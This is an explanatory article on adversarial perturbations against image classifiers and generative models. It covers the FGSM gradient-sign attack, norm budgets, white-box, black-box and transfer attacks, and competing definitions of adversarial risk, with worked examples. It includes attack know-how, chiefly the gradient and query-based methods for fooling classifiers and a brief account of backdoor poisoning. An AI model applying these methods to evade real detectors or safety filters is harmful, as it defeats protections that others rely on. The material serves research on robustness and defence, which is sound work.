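# Adversarial perturbations: definition, imperceptibility, and the goals of attacks on classifiers and generative models

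## What an adversarial perturbation is

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model fail as badly as possible, but that a person would not notice or would consider harmless. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known example, a pair of panda photographs that look the same. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from Google, labelled the first "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the second "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The images differ only by a faint pattern of coloured static, which the researchers computed from the network. The pattern changed each colour value by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

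The static is the adversarial perturbation, and the altered photograph is an adversarial example. The study of such attacks and defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counted more than 11,000 papers in the field from 2021 to July 2024. Researchers have proposed many defences, some of them promising, but Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) still describe the problem as far from solved in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*.

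### Images, models and gradients

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel is three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue. In the usual 8-bit format these are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers mostly divide them by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1. If one writes all the values in a single long row, the image becomes a vector x. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The perturbation is a second vector of the same length, usually written δ, and the altered image is the sum x + δ. (Notation varies: Goodfellow and colleagues write η for the perturbation, and other authors write r.)

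A model is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers. How it does this depends on its weights, a large set of internal numbers fixed by training. In the standard description, given in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), a classifier outputs one number per label. A final step called softmax makes these numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so that they can be treated as probabilities, and the classifier picks the label with the largest. The "confidence" in the panda example is this largest number. High confidence doesn't guarantee that the label is correct, since the classifier in that example confidently labeled a panda as a gibbon.

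A loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. A common loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. For the first panda photograph, the loss is −ln 0.577, or about 0.55. For the second, the model assigned 99.3% to "gibbon", which leaves at most 0.7% for "panda", so the loss is at least −ln 0.007, or about 5.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number on which the loss depends. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises when that number increases slightly, and together the slopes give the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Developers train a model by calculating the gradient with respect to its weights and moving the weights in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss. TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM* explains that an attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and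 takes the gradient with respect to the image. This gives a slope for each of the image's 150,528 values, so the attacker knows which values to raise and which to lower to increase the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues made their panda in one such step. They wrote J(θ, x, y) for the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x whose correct label is y, and computed

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. Every value in the image therefore moves by the same small amount ε, in the direction that increases the network's loss. The pattern looks like random noise, but the gradient determines the direction of every change.

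### The size of a change

Anyone can make a classifier fail by replacing the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. The idea of an adversarial perturbation has content only if the change stays small, and "small" needs a measure. Most of the literature uses the Lp norms. For a change δ with n values the general formula is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 2, this is the Euclidean length, or L2 norm. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and the limit, the L∞ norm, is the size of that change. L0 counts the values that changed, and is called a norm by convention. Carlini and Wagner instead count pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values has changed. Some papers also use L1, the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

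The measures can give very different sizes for the same image. Suppose every value in a 224 by 224 colour image changes by 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The L∞ size is 8/255, or 0.031. The L2 size is 0.031 multiplied by the square root of 150,528, the number of values in the image, which gives about 12.2. Now suppose instead that a black square, seven pixels on a side, turns white and nothing else changes.

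| Change to a 224 × 224 colour image | L0 (values) | L2 | L∞ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| A 7 × 7 black square turns white | 147 | 12.1 | 1 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 1.7 | 1 |

The first two changes are nearly the same size under the L2 norm, although one faintly alters the whole picture and the other leaves a white spot on it. The spot is 32 times as large as the faint change under the L∞ norm and about a thousandth as large under L0. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and they use these three because earlier work had used them.

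The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use, measured in the chosen norm. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, a colour value of 100 on the 0–255 scale may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and any number of values may change. Usually x + δ must also be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The 12.2 in the example above is therefore a maximum, because black pixels cannot get darker or white pixels lighter.

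A value of ε means little without the scale of the data and the task. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 0.25, a quarter of the whole range, on images of handwritten digits. They reasoned that each pixel in those images amounts to "ink" or "no ink", and that people can still read the altered digits easily. Buğday and colleagues, who perturbed the raw measurements of a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner, set ε at one millionth, which cannot be compared with 0.25. A success rate at a single ε is also weak evidence. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recommends plotting a model's accuracy as ε increases, because a model that is more accurate on clean data may lose accuracy faster under attack.

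### What the attacker attacks, when, and with what knowledge

A classifier assigns an input one of a fixed set of labels, so its failures are easy to recognise. A generative model, as the term is used here, turns an input into a new image, signal or text. This includes systems that write or draw, and networks that reconstruct a clean picture from an MRI scanner's measurements. Such a model usually has no single wrong output for an attacker to aim for. Buğday and colleagues note that attacks on generative models therefore tend to rely on a measure of similarity between the output and some reference. In their experiments, they made reconstruction networks draw a short white line that was absent from the clean reconstruction. NIST draws a similar boundary between "predictive AI" and "generative AI", and observes that people also use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging whether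 a text is positive or negative. The attacker's goal in those tasks is a wrong label, as it is with a classifier.

Attacks also differ in when the attacker intervenes. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's weights, so the finished model is flawed. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to a finished model. Adversarial perturbations in the ordinary sense are evasion attacks. A backdoor attack requires both kinds of tampering. The attacker plants a pattern in some of the training images and later adds the same pattern to an input to trigger the error.

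Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can calculate the gradient directly, as in the panda example. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read the answers, like any customer of a cloud service. If the answers include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and seeing how the scores change. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can still search along the boundary where the label changes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights.

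Attackers can also train their own substitute model, compute a perturbation on it with full access, and try the result on the real target. This often works because many adversarial examples that fool one model also fool others, a property called transferability. Carlini and Wagner cite transferability as a reason why assuming white-box access is realistic. Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Someone who attacks an image classifier, for example, knows that the inputs are pixels and can guess what kind of pictures the developers trained it on.

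Full access to the weights is a strong assumption. Researchers make it mainly to learn how a model holds up against the best-informed attacker. Real attackers often use simpler methods. NIST cites a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation.

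### Early history

NIST's chronology starts with a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, but continuous work on the subject began with spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied filters that give each word a weight and add up the weights. A spammer can beat such a filter by misspelling words that count against the message and inserting words that are common in legitimate mail. Starting with the most heavily weighted words keeps the number of changes low and the message readable. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began putting their text inside attached images in 2005. When filters began extracting text from images, spammers covered the images with random noise.

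Filters that add up weights are linear, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear support vector machine (a kind of classifier widely used before deep learning) that detected malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the files, and they suspected that the nonlinearity was protecting the detector. Biggio and Roli instead attribute the result to the attack, which suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one.

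*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) used the gradient to choose changes instead. The detectors it attacked counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a PDF file. Keywords are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without corrupting the file, so the attack could only add them, and its budget was the number of additions. Five to ten additions were enough to get malicious files past a linear detector almost every time. The nonlinear support vector machine took more additions to evade, but the attack succeeded against it too.

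Neural networks at first looked much sturdier, mainly because their score was nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each malicious file towards known legitimate ones, and many of the stalled attacks then succeeded. They also tested an attacker who lacked the detector and had to train a substitute on 100 sample files, a fifth as many as were used to train the original. Without the extra term, this attacker succeeded only slightly less often than one with full knowledge of the detector.

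Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep networks had learned, with no attacker in mind. They looked for the smallest change to a photograph that would change its label. Biggio and Roli report that the team expected the background or the shape of the object to change. The changes were almost invisible, but they led a well-known network to label every photograph in one set "ostrich", although it had labelled the originals correctly.

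Sources disagree about who was first. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), which shares authors with the PDF study, gives that study priority over the work on deep networks, while NIST credits both groups with independent discoveries in 2013. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" for their altered images, and researchers now apply it to the old spam messages too.

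## Three definitions of an adversarial example

There is little doubt that the attack in the panda example worked, because the network classified the original correctly and the altered photograph still shows a panda. Success is harder to judge when the classifier was already wrong about the original or when the change turned the input into something else. Researchers have settled such cases in different ways, so a classifier can look robust under one definition but fragile under another.

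### The broad definition

The broadest definition covers any input that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", with no requirement that the change be small. It comes from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), by Ian Goodfellow, Nicolas Papernot and four colleagues. The term had a narrower meaning when Goodfellow coined it for the paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

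In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) defended the wider meaning but acknowledged that the field has no agreed definition. Under this meaning, an attacker doesn't need to start from a clean image. Goodfellow's example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The photograph counts because Goodfellow had looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. The model's output is judged against correct behaviour rather than human perception, since people also make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. The attacker only has to intend a mistake, because if failed attempts didn't count, every model would have an error rate of 100% on adversarial examples and the figure would be useless for comparing models.

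*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the broad definition as f(x\*) ≠ O(x\*). Here f is the classifier, x\* is the attacker's input, and O is an "oracle" that gives the true label of any input, or marks it as garbage if it has none. The paper reports that this definition has proved difficult to work with because it depends on O. Measurements based on it need true labels for the attacker's inputs, but a test set has labels for only a tiny fraction of the 256^150,528 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. For most image tasks, the nearest thing to an oracle is a group of people, and Goodfellow points out that having people label every attack image is slow and expensive.

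Researchers usually get around this by taking a test image whose label is known, letting the attacker change it only slightly, and assuming that the label still applies. Goodfellow calls this "propagating" labels from nearby examples, and regards the resulting contest as a toy game for basic research, not a model of real attacks. The assumption makes automatic testing possible, but it does not settle what should happen when the original label is wrong for the changed image.

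### Three formal definitions

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what each one compares with the classifier's answer for the altered input. They write x for the original input, x′ for the altered input, h for the classifier, and c for the function that gives every input its one correct label. Each definition requires h(x′) to differ from one of three things: the classifier's answer for the original input, h(x); the original input's true label, c(x); or the altered input's true label, c(x′).

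Each comparison gives a different adversarial risk. In the table, B(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker can reach from x within the budget ε, and the probability is over inputs x drawn at random from the data.

| Definition | Condition | Adversarial risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | Pr[some x′ in B(x) has h(x′) ≠ h(x)] |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | Pr[some x′ in B(x) has h(x′) ≠ c(x)] |
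| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Pr[some x′ in B(x) has h(x′) ≠ c(x′)] |

An input x counts towards the risk if an adversarial example exists for it, even if nobody finds that example. With a budget of zero, the corrupted-instance and error-region risks both equal the ordinary error rate, while the prediction-change risk is zero because the input is unaltered. Diochnos and colleagues also measure robustness, the average distance from x to the nearest adversarial example, where a larger value is better.

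Szegedy and colleagues used the prediction-change definition. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the classifier receives a damaged copy of x and should still recover the label of the original. Under the error-region definition, an attack pushes x into the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. As *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) explains, learning theorists often call error-region robustness "exact in the ball" and corrupted-instance robustness "constant in the ball".

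The three definitions agree under two assumptions. The first is that the classifier was right about the original, so h(x) = c(x). The second, which Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, is that no change within the budget alters the true label, so c(x′) = c(x). Truth proximity alone makes the conditions h(x′) ≠ c(x) and h(x′) ≠ c(x′) equivalent, so the corrupted-instance and error-region risks are equal. The prediction-change definition matches them only if the classifier was also right about the original.

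### A worked example

A classifier with a single numeric input is enough to show how the definitions differ. Let x be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The true label is 1 when x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The classifier's threshold is slightly too high, so it outputs 1 only when x ≥ 0.3. It is wrong when 0 ≤ x < 0.3, an interval of length 0.3 out of a total of 2, so its ordinary error is 0.15. Suppose an attacker can move x by up to 0.2 in either direction.

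Under the prediction-change definition, the attacker has to move x across the classifier's threshold at 0.3. This is possible for every x from 0.1 to 0.5, an interval of length 0.4, so the risk is 0.4/2 = 0.20.

Under the corrupted-instance definition, the classifier's label for the perturbed input x′ must differ from the true label of the original input x. If x ≥ 0, the true label is 1, so the attacker needs an x′ below 0.3 and can reach one whenever x is below 0.5. If x < 0, the true label is 0, so the attacker would need to reach 0.3, which is too far away. The attack therefore succeeds only for x between 0 and 0.5, and the risk is 0.5/2 = 0.25.

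Under the error-region definition, x′ has to land where the classifier is wrong, between 0 and 0.3. The attacker can get there from any x between −0.2 and 0.5, an interval of length 0.7, so the risk is 0.35.

| Position of x | Share of inputs | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 to 0 | 0.10 | no | no | yes |
| 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 | no | yes | yes |
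| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.10 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.10 | yes | yes | yes |
| Total risk | | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Some of these entries are odd. At x = 0.2, the classifier wrongly answers 0. Moving the input to 0.35 changes the answer to 1, which is correct, but this still counts as a successful attack under prediction change. Half of the prediction-change risk comes from inputs that the classifier misclassified before the attack. At x = 0.05, the classifier is also wrong, but the attacker cannot move the input far enough to change its answer, so it counts as robust there under prediction change. At x = −0.1, the attacker can move the input to 0.05, which changes the true label from 0 to 1 while the classifier keeps answering 0. This is a failure only under the error-region definition.

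If the classifier is perfect, with its threshold at 0, the error-region risk is zero at any budget, because there is no error region to reach. The prediction-change risk is still 0.20, the same as for the flawed classifier, and the corrupted-instance risk is also 0.20. A classifier that always outputs 0 has a prediction-change risk of zero, although it is wrong on half of all inputs. Its corrupted-instance risk is 0.5 and its error-region risk is 0.6.

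The disagreement disappears if the data leave a wide enough gap around the boundary. Suppose that x falls only between −1 and −0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, still with equal probability throughout, and raise the budget to 0.4. The flawed classifier now labels every original input correctly, and no allowed perturbation moves an input across the true boundary at 0, so both assumptions hold. The attacker succeeds for x between 0.5 and 0.7 under all three definitions, so all three risks are 0.20.

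### Monotone conjunctions

Diochnos and colleagues studied how much the definitions could differ on a standard learning problem, that of learning monotone conjunctions. A monotone conjunction is a rule over a list of yes-or-no variables, or bits, that outputs 1 if every variable it mentions is 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, the rule "x₁ and x₅ and x₈" depends only on those three variables. The inputs are random strings of bits, with 0 and 1 equally likely at each position, and the attacker's budget is the number of bits it may flip.

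Let p be the number of variables in the classifier's rule and q the number in the true rule. Diochnos and colleagues proved the following about the average number of flips that an attacker needs:

- Under prediction change it is exactly p/2 + 2^(−p), so the true rule has no effect on it.
- Under corrupted instance it lies between p/4 and p + 1/2.
- Under error region it is infinite if the two rules are identical. Otherwise it lies between one sixteenth of the smaller of p and q, and one more than the smaller of p and q.

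The results therefore diverge when the classifier's rule is much longer than the true one. This happens in practice with FIND-S, a classic learning algorithm that starts with a rule that includes every variable. Each time it sees a training example whose true label is 1, it drops the variables that are 0 in that example, since the true rule cannot depend on them.

The experiments used 100 variables and 7,232 training examples. If the true rule includes 20 variables, about one random string in a million satisfies it, so the training set almost never contains an example with label 1. FIND-S then has nothing to learn from and returns the rule it started with, which includes all 100 variables. This classifier outputs 0 for practically every input and is almost always right, because the true label is almost always 0.

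A typical input has about 50 bits set to 0, and an attacker has to flip all of them to make the classifier answer 1. Only about 10 of those zeros belong to variables in the true rule. If the attacker flips just these 10, the correct answer becomes 1 and the classifier still answers 0. Experiments with 500 runs for each size of rule and 10,000 fresh inputs per run agree with this reasoning. For true rules of 20 to 99 variables, average robustness was about 50 flips under prediction change and corrupted instance, but only about q/2 under error region. The difference is just as large for attacks guaranteed to work on every possible input. With p = 100 and q = 20, 21 flips are enough under error region, while corrupted instance requires up to 100.

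FIND-S identified true rules of one to eight variables exactly, so no attack can make the resulting classifier wrong. For a rule of eight variables, the prediction-change formula still gives the classifier a robustness of only about four flips.

The size of the disagreement also depends on how the classifier learned. Diochnos and colleagues repeated the experiment with an algorithm that builds a short rule by adding, removing and swapping variables, with a limit of eight variables in this case. The three measures nearly coincided once the true rule had 20 or more variables, because the classifier's rule was then shorter than the true one. Random bit strings are very different from photographs, so these figures are weak evidence of how much the choice of definition matters for an image classifier. They do show that the choice can matter a great deal for an accurate classifier, even on a very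 simple problem.

### The case for the error region

Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error region because it is the only one of the three definitions that guarantees the classifier makes a mistake. Under it, a classifier identical to the truth has zero risk. They accept that the other two definitions can serve as approximations when the true label of x′ is unknown, but want to keep the definition of risk separate from the methods for estimating it. They then use the error region to prove limits on how robust any classifier of random bit strings can be.

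Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues reached the same preference from learning theory in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019). One of their examples is parity, where the true label depends on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even, so flipping any one of those bits changes the label. With a budget of one flip, a perfect parity classifier therefore has a corrupted-instance risk of 1, the worst possible.

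Under the corrupted-instance definition, a constant classifier can even have lower risk than a perfect one. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), a thesis, proves this for monotone conjunctions. If the true rule has three variables and the attacker can flip one, a perfect classifier has a risk of 1/2. It fails on the one eighth of inputs where all three variables are 1 and the three eighths where exactly one is 0, because a single flip changes its answer. A classifier that always answers 0 fails only on the one eighth of inputs whose true label is 1. Training a model to minimise this risk would therefore produce the constant classifier.

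The choice of definition also affects how to read theorems that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, discuss a result by Shafahi and colleagues that covers even perfect classifiers, under certain conditions on the data. That result defines adversarial examples by prediction change. A perfect classifier changes its prediction only when the true label changes, so its "adversarial examples" are inputs that it labels correctly. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, used the error-region definition in a similar theorem, which applies only to classifiers that already make some errors.

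In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) proposed a definition stricter than all three. The classifier must be right about x and wrong about x′, and x and x′ must have the same true label. In the interval example, only inputs between 0.3 and 0.5 qualify, which gives a risk of 0.10. They dispute the claim that a classifier must give up some accuracy to become robust, and attribute the apparent trade-off to the usual definition, which penalises a classifier for changing its answer where the true label changes. Under their definition, they prove that some classifiers achieve both the best possible accuracy and the lowest adversarial risk, provided that the reference for the true label is itself as accurate as any classifier can be. The proof allows the classifier to be any function, so it doesn't show that a real network could learn to be one of these classifiers.

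### Why robustness tests use the corrupted instance

The case for the corrupted-instance definition is mainly practical. A test set already contains the true label of each original, and the tester can get h(x′) by running the classifier. The error-region definition requires the true label of every altered input, so it needs the same oracle that made the broad definition hard to use. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) calls this definition "typically not measurable" for this reason. The prediction-change definition needs no true labels, but Wang and colleagues object that a network could satisfy it by always making the same incorrect prediction. The corrupted-instance definition avoids this problem because it counts ordinary mistakes towards the risk.

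RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, uses the corrupted-instance definition. A perturbation succeeds if the classifier's answer differs from the correct label of the original image (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*). Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which no allowed perturbation succeeds, or one minus the corrupted-instance risk. An early leader on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, had an ordinary accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of at most 66.56% under an L∞ budget of 8/255. Its corrupted-instance risk was therefore at least 33.44%. Of those 33.44 percentage points, 7.77 were ordinary errors and 25.67 came from images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

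Recent papers still follow the convention of comparing the classifier's answer with the original image's true label. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) defines robust accuracy this way. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use the same comparison in *Adversarial Frontiers*, although they criticise current tests for relying on a single budget and a fixed set of attacks.

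Whether this is a good substitute for the error region depends on truth proximity. Croce and colleagues rely on budgets that earlier researchers chose so that the true label should stay the same. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the three definitions nearly equivalent in practice if the classifier is accurate and the changes are small. That seems reasonable for CIFAR-10, where classes such as "boat" and "dog" lie far apart, according to the thesis on robust learning. It is less safe for handwritten digits, since some could pass for either a one or a seven even unaltered.

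## What "worst case" means

Adversarial risk depends on every perturbation within the budget, and there are far too many to check one by one. So researchers define the worst perturbation as the solution to an optimisation problem and search for it.

### Three ways to pose the search

Szegedy and colleagues wrote their search for the smallest change as follows, where l is the label that they wanted the network to give:

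minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

Here f is the classifier, n is the number of values in the image, and the last condition, a "box constraint", keeps the result a valid image. The condition f(x + δ) = l is harder to handle. It is either true or false, so it gives a search no slope to follow. The team therefore replaced it with a loss that falls as the network comes closer to answering l:

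minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ.

The weight c determines how heavily distortion is penalized. If c is too high, the best change is too small to alter the label, and if c is too low, the image changes more than it needs to. Szegedy and colleagues adjusted c until the solution had the label l. For one well-known photograph classifier, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

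Goodfellow and colleagues fixed the size of the change instead and looked for the greatest loss:

maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Their one-step formula for the panda is an approximate solution to this problem.

| Formulation | What the search looks for | What the attacker fixes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum distance | The smallest change that causes failure | What counts as failure |
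| Maximum loss | The greatest loss within the budget | The budget ε and the loss |
| Weighted sum | The best compromise between a small change and a damaging one | The weight c and the loss |

*Lecture 33 Adversarial Attack* (Chan, 2020) sorts all attacks into these three forms and states that all three reach the same optimum if the attacker tunes the parameters correctly. That is a reasonable claim for a linear classifier and a chosen target label, because the inputs with that label form a convex set, in which the straight line between any two points stays inside the set. The claim doesn't hold in general for neural networks, where some of the best trade-offs between size and damage don't minimize any weighted sum of the two. Szegedy and colleagues describe their weighted version as exact for convex losses and as an approximation for networks.

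The minimum-distance and maximum-loss forms are linked for every model, because an attack with budget ε can succeed only if ε is at least d, the distance from the image to the nearest failure. Knowing d for every test image would therefore give the classifier's robust accuracy at every budget, while a fixed-budget test gives it only at the budget tested. The two forms produce different adversarial examples. A minimum-distance attack stops as soon as the label changes, so the top two labels are almost tied. A maximum-loss attack continues until it has used its budget, so it tends to produce confident errors like the 99.3% "gibbon".

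Maximising the loss is also slightly different from causing an error. Suppose a classifier with three labels gives the correct label 40% on one input and the others 30% each. It is right, and its loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. On a second input, it gives the correct label 45% and one wrong label 55%. It is now wrong, but its loss is lower, at 0.80. A search for the greatest loss would select the first input, which the classifier gets right. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, avoid this problem by testing robustness with the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The classifier is robust on an image if the smallest margin within the budget is above zero.

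### The linear case

For a linear classifier one can work out the worst perturbation by hand. The classifier computes a score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and picks one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε, independently of the rest, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The term wᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and is as big as the budget allows, and it then equals ε|wᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore

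δ = ε · sign(w),

and it raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or ε times the L1 norm of w. To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker reverses every sign.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each value goes up or down by ε. The perturbation is just as large under the L∞ norm, but the terms mostly cancel, and the average shift is zero. Since the coin tosses are independent, the variances of the terms add up to ε²(w₁² + … + wₙ²). The typical size of the shift is the square root of this sum, or ε times the L2 norm of w.

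The worst case is stronger than random noise by a factor of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. If all n weights have the same magnitude m, the L1 norm is nm and the L2 norm is m√n, so the factor is √n, or about 388 for 150,528 values. Uneven weights give a smaller factor, down to 1 if the classifier uses only one value.

For example, suppose every weight is 0.001 or −0.001 and an image's score is 2. With a budget of 8/255, the worst perturbation shifts the score by 4.7, enough to change the label. Noise of the same size with random signs typically shifts it by 0.012. For the typical shift to reach 2, the noise would have to change each pixel value by about 5, but valid values only range from 0 to 1.

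Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this calculation that linear behavior can explain adversarial examples. For a fixed budget per value, the shift in the score grows with the number of values in the image, so many tiny changes add up to a large one. The formula is exact for logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability. When they tested it on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They also proposed that the same attack works on neural networks because designers keep them close to linear to make training easier.

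Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation points along w and shifts the score by ε‖w‖₂, while a perturbation of the same length in a random direction typically shifts it by ε‖w‖₂/√n. The factor between them is √n for any weights. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the √n factor also holds, up to constants, for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) curves only slightly. In their experiments, the estimates were accurate for deep networks.

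Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can use only m randomly chosen directions out of n but can pick the worst combination of them. Such an attacker needs a perturbation about √(n/m) times as long as the smallest possible one, which is only 10 times as long with 1% of the directions. An attack can therefore be mostly random and still do far more damage than pure noise.

### Adversarial and random noise compared

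Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial and random changes on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, which for random noise is its standard deviation. Adversarial changes with average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced the accuracy of two small neural networks to 0%, and an average distortion of 0.062 did the same to a linear classifier. Under Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly five times the adversarial distortion, the two networks misclassified only 5.0% and 4.3% of the digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, yet 51% were still classified correctly.

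Training on random noise does little to protect against the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits after randomly raising or lowering each pixel by ε, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits. The same kind of network misclassified 89.4% when trained without the noise and 17.9% when trained on adversarial examples. Random changes mostly cancel out, so most noisy digits were no harder to classify than the originals.

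Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling around an image almost never hits. The pockets might still be so densely spread that almost every image is near one. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains adversarial examples more simply, by the errors that classifiers make on noisy images.

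Take a linear classifier and an image at a distance d from its decision boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The classifier fails when it exceeds d, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. Solving for the distance gives

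d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If a classifier has a flat decision boundary and misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the image. The noise has a typical L2 length of σ√n, which is 5.54 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The nearest adversarial example is therefore about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is, even though the boundary has no pockets of error.

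Ford and colleagues checked this formula on neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used it to predict the distance to the nearest error. For most images, the prediction was close to the distance of the nearest error that an attack could find. In one case, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The predicted distance to the nearest such error was 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. The formula is a good guide to the typical scale, but errors in noise can be a poor guide to the distance of the nearest failure.

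For images that are already noisy, the link is proven for any classifier. If a classifier misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. To remove adversarial examples near noisy images, a developer must therefore reduce the error rate in noise almost to zero. No such theorem covers the clean image, and Ford and colleagues report an exception, an MNIST network that adversarial training had made more robust to small perturbations but no better at classifying noisy digits.

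A worst case shows that a failure exists, but gives little information about how often it would happen by chance. Under the linear formula, an error at a distance of 0.23 occurs in one noisy copy out of 100 when σ is 0.1, and in about one out of 600,000 when σ is 0.05. The likelihood that noise from a given source, such as a camera or medical scanner, will cause the failure depends on the size and pattern of that noise, so it has to be tested separately.

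### A bound for random bit strings

Diochnos and colleagues proved a limit on robustness that applies to every classifier of random n-bit strings. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, an attacker can raise its error to 50% by flipping up to about 1.17√n bits in each string, or to 99% by flipping up to about 2.34√n. These figures are for long strings. A slightly weaker bound holds at any length, with 1.52√n flips enough to reach 50% error. All of these results use the error-region definition.

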